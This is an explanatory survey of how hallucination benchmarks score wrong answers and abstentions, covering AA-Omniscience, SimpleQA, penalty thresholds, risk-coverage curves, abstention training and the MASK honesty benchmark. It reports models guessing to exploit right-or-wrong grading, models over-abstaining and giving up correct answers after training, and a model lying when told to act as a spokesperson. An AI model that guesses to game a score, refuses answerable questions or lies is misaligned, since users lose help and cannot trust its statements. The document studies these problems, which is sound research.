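A very low hallucination rate may only mean that a model rarely answers. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why abstaining can be easier for a small model. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how sure it is.

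The reversal between models A and B also occurs with real models. Jackson and colleagues found an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64% for Grok 4, compared with 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These figures imply that Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Leaving aside partial answers, about 50% of Grok 4's answers were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's. Grok 4's net score was about 0 and Haiku's about −6.

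The net score also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that always abstains gets 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested, because only three had more correct answers than wrong ones.

### How the F-score rewards guessing

SimpleQA's F-score gives some credit for caution. Wei and colleagues note that a model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it attempts can match that score with about 19% of all questions correct.

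But the F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model always gains by answering when it is more than 50% sure. The real break-even point is lower. Let *D* be the denominator of the F-score before one more question, and let *q* be the chance that the model's answer to that question is right. Abstaining adds 1 to the denominator, while answering adds 2 to it and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator:

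- Score after abstaining = 2*c* / (*D* + 1)
- Expected score after answering = (2*c* + 2*q*) / (*D* + 2)

The second is higher when *q* exceeds *c* / (*D* + 1), which is almost exactly half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% in 2024, so an answer with a 20% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. For GPT-4o-mini, whose F-score was 8.6%, a 5% chance would have been enough. The incentive to guess is therefore greater for weaker models.

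In the same tests, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on F-score, 38.4% to 35.0%, and on accuracy, 38.2% to 28.9%. But GPT-4o abstained on 1% of questions and got 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 35% and got 36.1% wrong. If the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads with −7 to GPT-4o's −23.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Plain accuracy rewards guessing even more than the F-score does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this reward for guessing is a main reason hallucinations persist.

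Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't memorized. Under certain assumptions, they expect a model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear only once in the training text.

The second part concerns later training, which could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Any answer with a chance of being right has an expected score above 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the student is. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of a blank.

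Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, as well as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

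OpenAI's post about the paper, which has the same title, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures from the GPT-5 system card, the technical document published with that model. The other rows are calculated from those figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | **24%** |
| Wrong | **26%** | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
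| Attempted accuracy | **46%** | 24% |
| F-score | **30%** | 24% |
| Correct minus wrong | **−4** | −51 |
| AA-Omniscience formula | **33%** | 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher than the newer model on accuracy but worse on every other measure. A leaderboard based on accuracy would not show that o4-mini gave wrong answers almost three times as often. If "accuracy" meant the F-score, as it does in *Chinese SafetyQA*, the newer model would score higher on accuracy too.

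For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer model but got only two more right, so the newer model's accuracy was only slightly lower despite its abstentions. This doesn't prove that the newer model would have gained almost nothing by guessing, because the two models may have answered different questions correctly.

### Deriving the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model how large the penalty is. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The model should answer when its confidence is above *t*.

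Suppose the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right. Its expected score from answering is:

- *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive when *q* is greater than *t* and negative when it is less. Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*.

With *t* at 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in the net score used by AA-Omniscience. With *t* at 90%, it loses 9 points. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a *t* of 75%, but this seems to be a slip, because their formula gives 3. Abstaining is better than blindly guessing a birthday if the penalty is above 1/364 of a point.

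Penalizing wrong answers is a much older practice than language models. Kalai and colleagues mention several exams that use or used it, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Wei and colleagues had also suggested a penalty for SimpleQA, and noted that none of the models they tested in 2024 would have scored above zero with a penalty of 9.

The new part of the proposal is to state *t* in each question's instructions, in the main benchmarks as well as in special hallucination tests. A model could then adjust to the penalty, answering freely when *t* is low and rarely when it is high. If the penalty is secret, the value the designers chose can determine whether a cautious model outscores one that answers more often.

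### Two leaders in late 2026

AA-Omniscience v1.1 replaced the original test in October 2026. Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions, removing ones that had become too easy. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, has the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Fable 5.1 therefore answered 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is about 59%, found by solving *A* − 0.11 × (100 − *A*) = 54, where *A* is accuracy in percent. Both derived figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

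| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **68%** | 59% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 22% | **5%** |
| Abstained or partially correct | 10% | 37% |
| Attempted accuracy | 76% | **93%** |
| F-score | 72% | 72% |
| Net score | 46 | **54** |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | **11%** |

Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers and Gemini 4 Carbon gives the fewest wrong ones, but the F-score doesn't distinguish between them. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about +17 and Fable 5.1 about −130. In 2024 no model scored above zero on SimpleQA with that penalty, although the two tests have different questions.

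The penalty at which two models tie depends on what share of the extra answers from one model are correct. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 27 more answers that are graded correct or wrong than Gemini 4 Carbon does. It has about 9 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones, so correct answers make up about 35% of the difference, and the two models tie when *t* is 35%. Fable 5.1 is better for users who would accept answers with less than a 35% chance of being right, such as someone collecting leads to check later, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for everyone else.

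The next table gives the same calculation for other pairs, per 100 questions.

| Model that answers more | Model that answers less | Extra correct | Extra wrong | Tie at *t* = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Model B | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9 | 17 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 25 | 27% |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 2 | 49 | 4% |

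Model A therefore beats B at any threshold below 80%. At 80% both score −76, so a user with a threshold that high would be better off with no answers than with either model.

The second row comes from the original version of AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% versus 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% versus 63.6%). The net score stayed level, so the new model is better, worse or the same depending on the score used. Similarly, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

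Artificial Analysis also publishes a general ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total, but instead of the net score, the Index uses accuracy (10%) and one minus the hallucination rate (5%). The Index therefore shares the odd properties of the hallucination rate. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.11 for its higher hallucination rate, so its Index score would fall slightly.

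The Index gives some weight to abstention. AA-Omniscience is the only one of its nine tests for which Artificial Analysis describes any reward for abstaining. In another, HLE-Diamond, models are asked to state how confident they are, but Artificial Analysis scores only whether the answer is right.

### Objections to the penalty

One objection is that no grading scheme can solve the problem because hallucination is mathematically inevitable. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) agree that right-or-wrong grading encourages fabrication, but they prove that every model gets some questions wrong. Their proof constructs a set of right answers that differs from the model's answers at least once.

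In response to claims that hallucinations are inevitable, OpenAI argues that they are avoidable because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible if an abstention doesn't count as a hallucination. The theorem implies that no model can answer everything correctly, but a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The theorem therefore gives little guidance on how often a model should guess.

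Deciding who should set *t* is harder. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong album release date, yet AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for health, law and software alike. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the real harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the task and the user. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the model is told what it is. That makes the test fair to models, but a hospital still wouldn't know which model to choose. If developers publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, users can at least apply their own penalty, although a model told about that penalty might have behaved differently. A single penalty would also still count a date that is one day off as heavily as an invented court case.

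A stated threshold also helps only if models can estimate how likely they are to be right. Wei and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers, and all of them consistently overstated it, though larger models did so less. An overconfident model told to answer only above 75% confidence would answer too often. In a simple example of the problem, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

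The AA-Omniscience prompt tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, yet 33 of the 36 models in the original study gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones. The prompt doesn't specify how much better, so these results don't show how models would respond to an exact penalty. Testing that would require running the same model with several values of *t*. The next section covers such comparisons and training methods for abstention.

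Finally, changing the scores might not change how developers train their models. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument for new scores depends on developers training models to do well on popular leaderboards. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues offer no experiment in which a new scoring rule led to different training. OpenAI's comparison also suggests that developers needn't wait for new leaderboards, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions even though most benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

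Evidence from the first year of AA-Omniscience is mixed. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates. The top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 had a net score of about 43 on the same version of the test, but its hallucination rate was 73%, so the improvement came from greater accuracy rather than more abstention.

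Google's models seem to have moved in the other direction. Jackson and colleagues cited Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model with relatively high accuracy but too many hallucinations. On the v1.1 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the two lowest hallucination rates, at 4% and 11%. The new scoring may have encouraged that change, but it did not lead both companies to make their models abstain more.

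## Whether a method improves the trade-off between errors and abstentions

A method that makes a model abstain more often will nearly always reduce its wrong answers, even if the model declines questions at random. Users can judge whether the change is worthwhile from a score that penalizes wrong answers, but not whether the model has become better at choosing which questions to decline. Researchers test this by varying how many questions the model answers and tracking how its errors change.

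### The risk-coverage curve

The model first answers every question and gives each answer a confidence score. Researchers then choose a cut-off and withhold every answer that scores below it. Coverage is the share of questions still answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or one minus attempted accuracy. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every cut-off. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to decide.

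Suppose a model answers ten questions, and in order of confidence the answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

| Answers given | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Risk | 0% | 17% | 25% | 40% |

Going from eight answers to six lowers the risk from 25% to 17%, but this only moves the model along its curve, and raising the cut-off would do the same. A method shifts the curve if it lowers the risk at the same coverage, for example by getting all six of the most confident answers right.

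A single pair of results can't show whether a method improves the trade-off or only changes how often the model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, compared with 8%) but also far fewer right ones. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

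The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the whole curve, and lower is better. For *N* questions, it is the average risk over all possible cut-offs, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes:

- AURC = (1/*N*) × Σ Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the risk when the model gives only its *i* most confident answers. In the example, AURC is 0.19. If the six right answers had all come first, it would still be 0.11 because the other four answers are wrong. AURC therefore depends on how often the model is right as well as on how well its confidence ranks the answers.

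### Calibrated but unable to tell right from wrong

Many papers report calibration instead, which is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, and then:

- ECE = Σ (n_b / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

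Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure together with AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

Good calibration doesn't require any discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer. The table compares it with two invented models that also get 60 of 100 questions right. The "split" model states 90% confidence in 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 30% confidence in the other 50, 15 of which are right. The "overconfident" model gives the same answers but states 99% confidence in the first group and 80% in the second.

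| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 10% |
| Overconfident | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 10% |

The constant model has a perfect ECE, but no cut-off can reduce its risk below 40%. The overconfident model has the worst ECE and Brier score, yet its curve is identical to the split model's. Its stated percentages are misleading, but a developer who picks the cut-off from test data could still use them.

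Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. According to their Princeton University group's summary in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has followed different trends on the two benchmarks and has sometimes worsened. The leaderboard's overall score for predictability is based on the Brier score, which can improve through better calibration alone. Because the agents were completing tasks rather than answering factual questions, these trends may not carry over directly to hallucination.

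### How many right answers a lower error rate costs

Yona and colleagues argue that neither ECE nor AUROC shows how many correct answers a model must give up to reach a target error rate. They propose instead plotting utility, the share of all questions answered correctly, against the error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly. This curve has the same shape as an ROC curve, but its height depends on the model's accuracy and its width on the share of wrong answers.

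Yona and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 25,000 simulated answers, of which 25% are wrong. The confidence scores are almost perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means withholding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the share withheld is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. Yona and colleagues found AUROC values of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 in earlier work on realistic factual questions.

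How many right answers a model must withhold to reach a 5% error rate can depend on whether the rate is a share of all questions or of the answers given. The main simulation uses all questions. Per 100 questions, the model goes from 75 right and 25 wrong answers to about 36 right and 5 wrong, so it loses about half of its right answers, and about 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. If the target were 5% of the answers given, the distributions behind the simulation imply that the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers.

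AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers are lost when a model abstains to avoid errors, either. Suppose one model's confidence scores separate 42% of its right answers from all of its errors, but don't distinguish the other right answers from errors. A second model's scores separate 42% of its errors from all of its right answers, but don't distinguish the other errors from right answers. Both models have an AUROC of 0.71. Removing 80% of the errors by abstaining on the lowest-scoring answers also removes 46% of the first model's right answers and 66% of the second's.

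*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports points on the curve as well as AUROC. It compares confidence scores from models verifying their own answers with a score based on the average probability of the answer's words. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, verification lowered the risk at 80% coverage from 37% to 27%. If the user accepts a risk of 10%, verification lets the model answer 46% of the questions instead of 1%. On TruthfulQA, verification lowered the risk at 80% coverage only from 44% to 40%, and another simple probability score did better than verification.

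### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

Many abstention studies publish only one result from before training and one from after. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The model responds to ordinary chat prompts, and a second model compares each response with web pages collected for that prompt. A response that contradicts the pages receives a reward of 0, and any other response receives 1.

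"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer. A model trained only to maximize this reward could abstain every time. A second term in the training objective discourages this by penalizing the model for moving too far from the original model's behavior.

On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the trained model abstains on 55.2% of questions. It answers the other 44.8% and gets 40.2% of those right, so it gets 18.0% of all questions right and 26.8% wrong. The original model gets 71.2% of all questions wrong, and its attempted accuracy is 22.3%. So it must answer 71.2 / 0.777 = 91.6% of questions, abstain on 8.4% and get 20.4% right.

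| PopQA, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 22.3% |
| Original model, extra abstentions at random | 10.0 | 34.8 | 55.2 | 22.3% |
| After training | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 40.2% |
| Original model, extra abstentions only on errors | 20.4 | 24.4 | 55.2 | 45.6% |

Random abstention would have removed about half of the wrong answers, but also half of the right ones. Training removed 62% of the wrong answers and only 12% of the right ones. That is much closer to perfect selection than to chance. (The paper's abstract describes the results as 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Those are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%.)

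On PopQA, training removes 2.4 right answers and 44.4 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, training raises the score when a wrong answer loses more than 2.4 / 44.4 = 0.055 points, a threshold almost any user would accept. On GPQA the threshold is about 0.2. But if a wrong answer loses more than 18.0 / 26.8 = 0.67 points, a model that never answers scores higher on PopQA than the trained model. With the one-point penalty of AA-Omniscience, for example, the original model would score −51, the trained one −9, and a model that never answers 0.

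Chen and colleagues don't test whether training improved the trade-off more than a cut-off on the original model's confidence would have, but their counts allow an estimate. To match the trained model, a cut-off would have to keep 88% of the original model's right answers and 38% of its wrong ones. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, that requires an AUROC of about 0.86, just above the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature. The trained model therefore probably selects its answers at least as well as a good confidence score would. A direct test would still be better, because PopQA includes many obscure subjects, which may make errors unusually easy to predict.

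### Training compared with a confidence cut-off

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for three other training methods. R-Tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for an abstention. UCPO is similar but adjusts the rewards during training. The researchers applied each method to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested the trained models on three sets of factual questions. They set a confidence cut-off on each original model so that it answered the same share of questions as the trained model.

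The cut-off in the second column below uses semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement among repeated answers. The last column shows results for a model trained only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, combined with a probe of the model's internal state. Each figure is the average risk over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Coverage matched to | Trained to abstain | Cut-off on the original model | Cut-off after training for accuracy |
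|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | **20.9%** |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | **22.6%** |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | **26.0%** |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a cut-off on a model with no new training at all. TruthRL did better, and Zhang and colleagues derived a formula to find out why:

- Risk = r₀/*c* − G_ans − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × G_dis

Here *c* is coverage and r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that the method corrects, divided by the number of answers given. G_dis is the share of abstentions that replace a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A method corrects three answers, makes no correct answers wrong, and abstains on 40 questions, 32 of which the model had got wrong. Five of the remaining 60 answers are wrong, so the risk is 5/60, or 8.3%. The formula gives the same result: 0.667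 − 0.05 − 0.667 × 0.8 = 8.3%.

For TruthRL, 84.3% of abstentions replaced a wrong answer, compared with 84.6% for the semantic entropy cut-off. TruthRL's advantage came from G_ans, which averaged 5.1%. The method made the models better at answering, but it was no better than the cut-off at choosing which questions to decline. Adding accuracy training to the cut-off closed the gap. The cut-off's remaining lead over TruthRL is small. With the probe, it had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL, but the probe needs answers already marked as right or wrong.

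A method can also improve the selection of which answers to give without changing the answers themselves. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to predict whether each answer from Qwen3-14B was right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the model's own confidence. Averaged over two confidence thresholds, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% while risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

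That average exaggerates the gain in coverage, because at the stricter threshold the original filter let through only two answers out of 2,000. The looser threshold gives a fairer comparison because coverage was nearly equal, at 40% and 41%. At that threshold, risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. Both systems chose from the same answers, so better selection really shifted the curve. This also suggests that discrimination can improve somewhat, although Yona and colleagues conjecture that it has fundamental limits.

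The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Its AUROC was again higher than the original confidence score's (0.79 compared with 0.65). But Terven and colleagues had calibrated it on TriviaQA, and at a threshold of 65% only 54% of the answers it released were right. Under their scoring rule, always abstaining would have scored better. Calibration therefore still matters when nobody can adjust the cut-off with marked answers from the new domain. A review of 150 responses found 40 that exact matching had wrongly marked as errors, but correcting those did not bring the score on NQ-Open above zero.

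### Varying the reward for abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for an abstention, and varied *r*. Like a penalty for wrong answers, the abstention reward sets a confidence threshold for answering, which in this case is (1 + *r*)/2. The threshold is 50% when *r* is 0 and 65% when *r* is 0.3.

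The model's behavior was much less smooth than this formula. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, the small model Granite-3.3-2B abstained on 7% of questions when trained with an abstention reward of −0.25, 78% with a reward of 0 and 100% with a reward of 0.3. Abstaining on every question earns 0.30 per question under the last reward, and the version trained with a reward of 0 would have earned about 0.32, so the reward provided little incentive to keep answering the questions the model could get right.

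Zhang and colleagues had the opposite difficulty with TruthRL. Three different rewards changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases. In both studies, changing the reward was a poor way to reach a particular coverage, whereas a cut-off can be set at any level without retraining.

The next table shows some of Jha and colleagues' other results. "None" is the original model with the option to abstain.

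| Model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | None | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 71% |
| | Reward of 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 67% |
| | Reward of 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |
| Granite, mathematics | None | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 46% |
| | Reward of −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 66% |
| | R-Tuning, then reward of −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 39% |

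With a reward of 0, Qwen3-4B gave about as many wrong answers as before and ten percentage points fewer right ones. With a reward of 0.3, it did better than random abstention, which would have left about 41% right and 17% wrong. But it lost about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the training helps only if a wrong answer loses at least one point. For binary retrieval-augmented reward on PopQA, the break-even penalty was 0.055 points. The difference is partly due to Qwen3-4B starting with far fewer errors to remove. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so a share near 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

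The mathematics results better illustrate how an error rate can mislead. The last two rows have almost the same share of wrong answers, about 34%, so they would look equally successful if judged by hallucination rate over all questions. But one version of Granite solved 66% of the problems and the other 21%. The second did worse than random abstention, which would have left about 25% right and 30% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute its poor results to the R-Tuning step, after which "I don't know" made up about 60% of responses.

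### Hallucination F1

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, propose a score that counts unnecessary abstentions. They estimate these as the questions that the original model answered correctly but the trained one declines. With C right answers, X wrong answers and R⁻ unnecessary abstentions:

- Precision = C / (C + X)
- Recall = C / (C + R⁻)
- Hallucination F1 = harmonic mean of precision and recall

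Precision here is the same as attempted accuracy. Recall depends on the original model, so two models with identical results can have different scores. Suppose each model answers 60 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. If the first model's original version got only those 60 right, the first model has a recall of 100% and an F1 of 86%. If the second model's original version got those 60 right and another 15 that the model now declines, the second model has a recall of 80% and an F1 of 77%. Altinisik and colleagues intend the score only for comparing methods applied to the same model.

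They used it to evaluate VeriFY, which trains a model to draft an answer, generate a related question, answer that too, and abstain if the two answers conflict. They compared it with knowledge probing, which, like R-Tuning, teaches the model to decline questions it got wrong. Their tables omit the original model's F1, but it is easy to calculate because the original model can't decline a question that it has answered correctly, so its recall is 100%. The table adds these values to their results on TriviaQA.

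| Hallucination F1 | No method | Knowledge probing | Best version of VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.1 | 78.5 | **82.0** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 82.8 | **87.5** |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.5 | 86.4 | **91.2** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | **91.5** | 88.5 | 91.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the original model has a higher F1 score than any method tested. VeriFY can still be an improvement under a different scoring rule. Its best version reduced wrong answers from 14.8% to 9.7% and right answers from 79.9% to 75.8%. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, this raises the total score when a wrong answer loses more than 0.8 points. F1 fixes the relative weight of right and wrong answers, and it gives the original model a large advantage by setting its recall at 100%.

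On Gemma-2-9B, one version of VeriFY gave more right answers than knowledge probing (70.5% compared with 64.3%) and slightly fewer wrong ones (6.6% compared with 6.9%). It is therefore better for any penalty on wrong answers. The version with the highest F1 gave 74.7% right answers and 10.0% wrong ones, so whether it beats knowledge probing depends on the penalty.

### Losses on other tasks

Training a model to abstain may also make it worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues checked this most thoroughly, using ten scores for following instructions, knowledge, reasoning and programming. The average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. A similar method with a graded reward for factuality lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, the score fell only to 53.9.

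However, they stopped training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, so the procedure ruled out large losses. The two knowledge scores also came from prompts that required an answer. On PopQA, this score was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model had clearly not lost its knowledge. But these prompts can't measure whether the model has become too reluctant to use that knowledge when it is allowed to abstain.

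Altinisik and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check for lost knowledge, and knowledge probing lowered Gemma-2-9B's score only from 71.9% to 71.6%. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the same training reduced its correct answers from 37.0% to 15.7%. VeriFY reduced them less, to 30.8% in the version with the highest F1 on TriviaQA. Both methods trained the model only on TriviaQA, and the losses appeared when it was given questions from another dataset and could decline to answer.

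Jha and colleagues report results only for the medical and mathematical questions, and Zhang and colleagues leave tasks other than factual questions to future work. Terven and colleagues' selector partly avoids the problem because it leaves the answering model unchanged. A developer can switch the selector off for programming or creative writing, but can't do the same when a model has been trained to abstain.

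## Honesty scores and the difference between lying and being wrong

Two models can give the same false answer for different reasons. Suppose both put the 2020 US poverty rate below 5%, when it was 11.4%. One gives this answer whenever anyone asks, so it is mistaken. The other gives the right figure to a neutral question and the false one only when told to act as a politician's spokesperson. That model has lied, but the scores described so far count both answers as the same error.

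Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Accuracy compares the belief with the truth, and honesty compares the statement with the belief. An ordinary factual test compares only the statement with the truth, so it can even mark a lie as correct:

| Model's belief | Model's statement | Belief accurate? | Statement honest? | Factual test |
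|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | No | Correct |

An honesty score therefore needs an estimate of what the model believes.

### TruthfulQA and the "No comment" problem

Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present truthfulness tests as honesty tests. The best-known example is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, whatever the model believes.

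By this definition "No comment" is always truthful, so a model that declined every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty the question raises. They loosely compare the two measures to precision and recall. Hintsanen's abstention test, built from the same questions, deliberately rewards declining to answer.

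| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| GPT-3-175B, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| "No comment" every time | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3 with this prompt was the most truthful model tested, but almost two thirds of its true answers were uninformative. Changing the prompt significantly affected the share of true answers but not the share that were both true and informative. A prompt could therefore look like a successful mitigation method when answers are scored only for truth, yet have no significant effect when they must also be informative.

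### What the multiple-choice version measures

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. Lin and colleagues calculated the model's probability of producing each of several true and false reference answers, and the score is the true answers' share of the total. The score covers only the supplied answers, which may differ from what the model would write itself.

Other researchers later began showing models all the choices and asking them to pick one. TruthfulQA's developers acknowledge in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that this format allows test-taking tricks. For example, many wrong choices are paraphrases of each other, so a model can rule them out without knowing the subject. The developers released a new version with one true and one false answer per question. They argue that models had probably not exploited the tricks much, because nearly all scored higher with two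 choices than with many. This is weak evidence, since guessing also works better with two choices.

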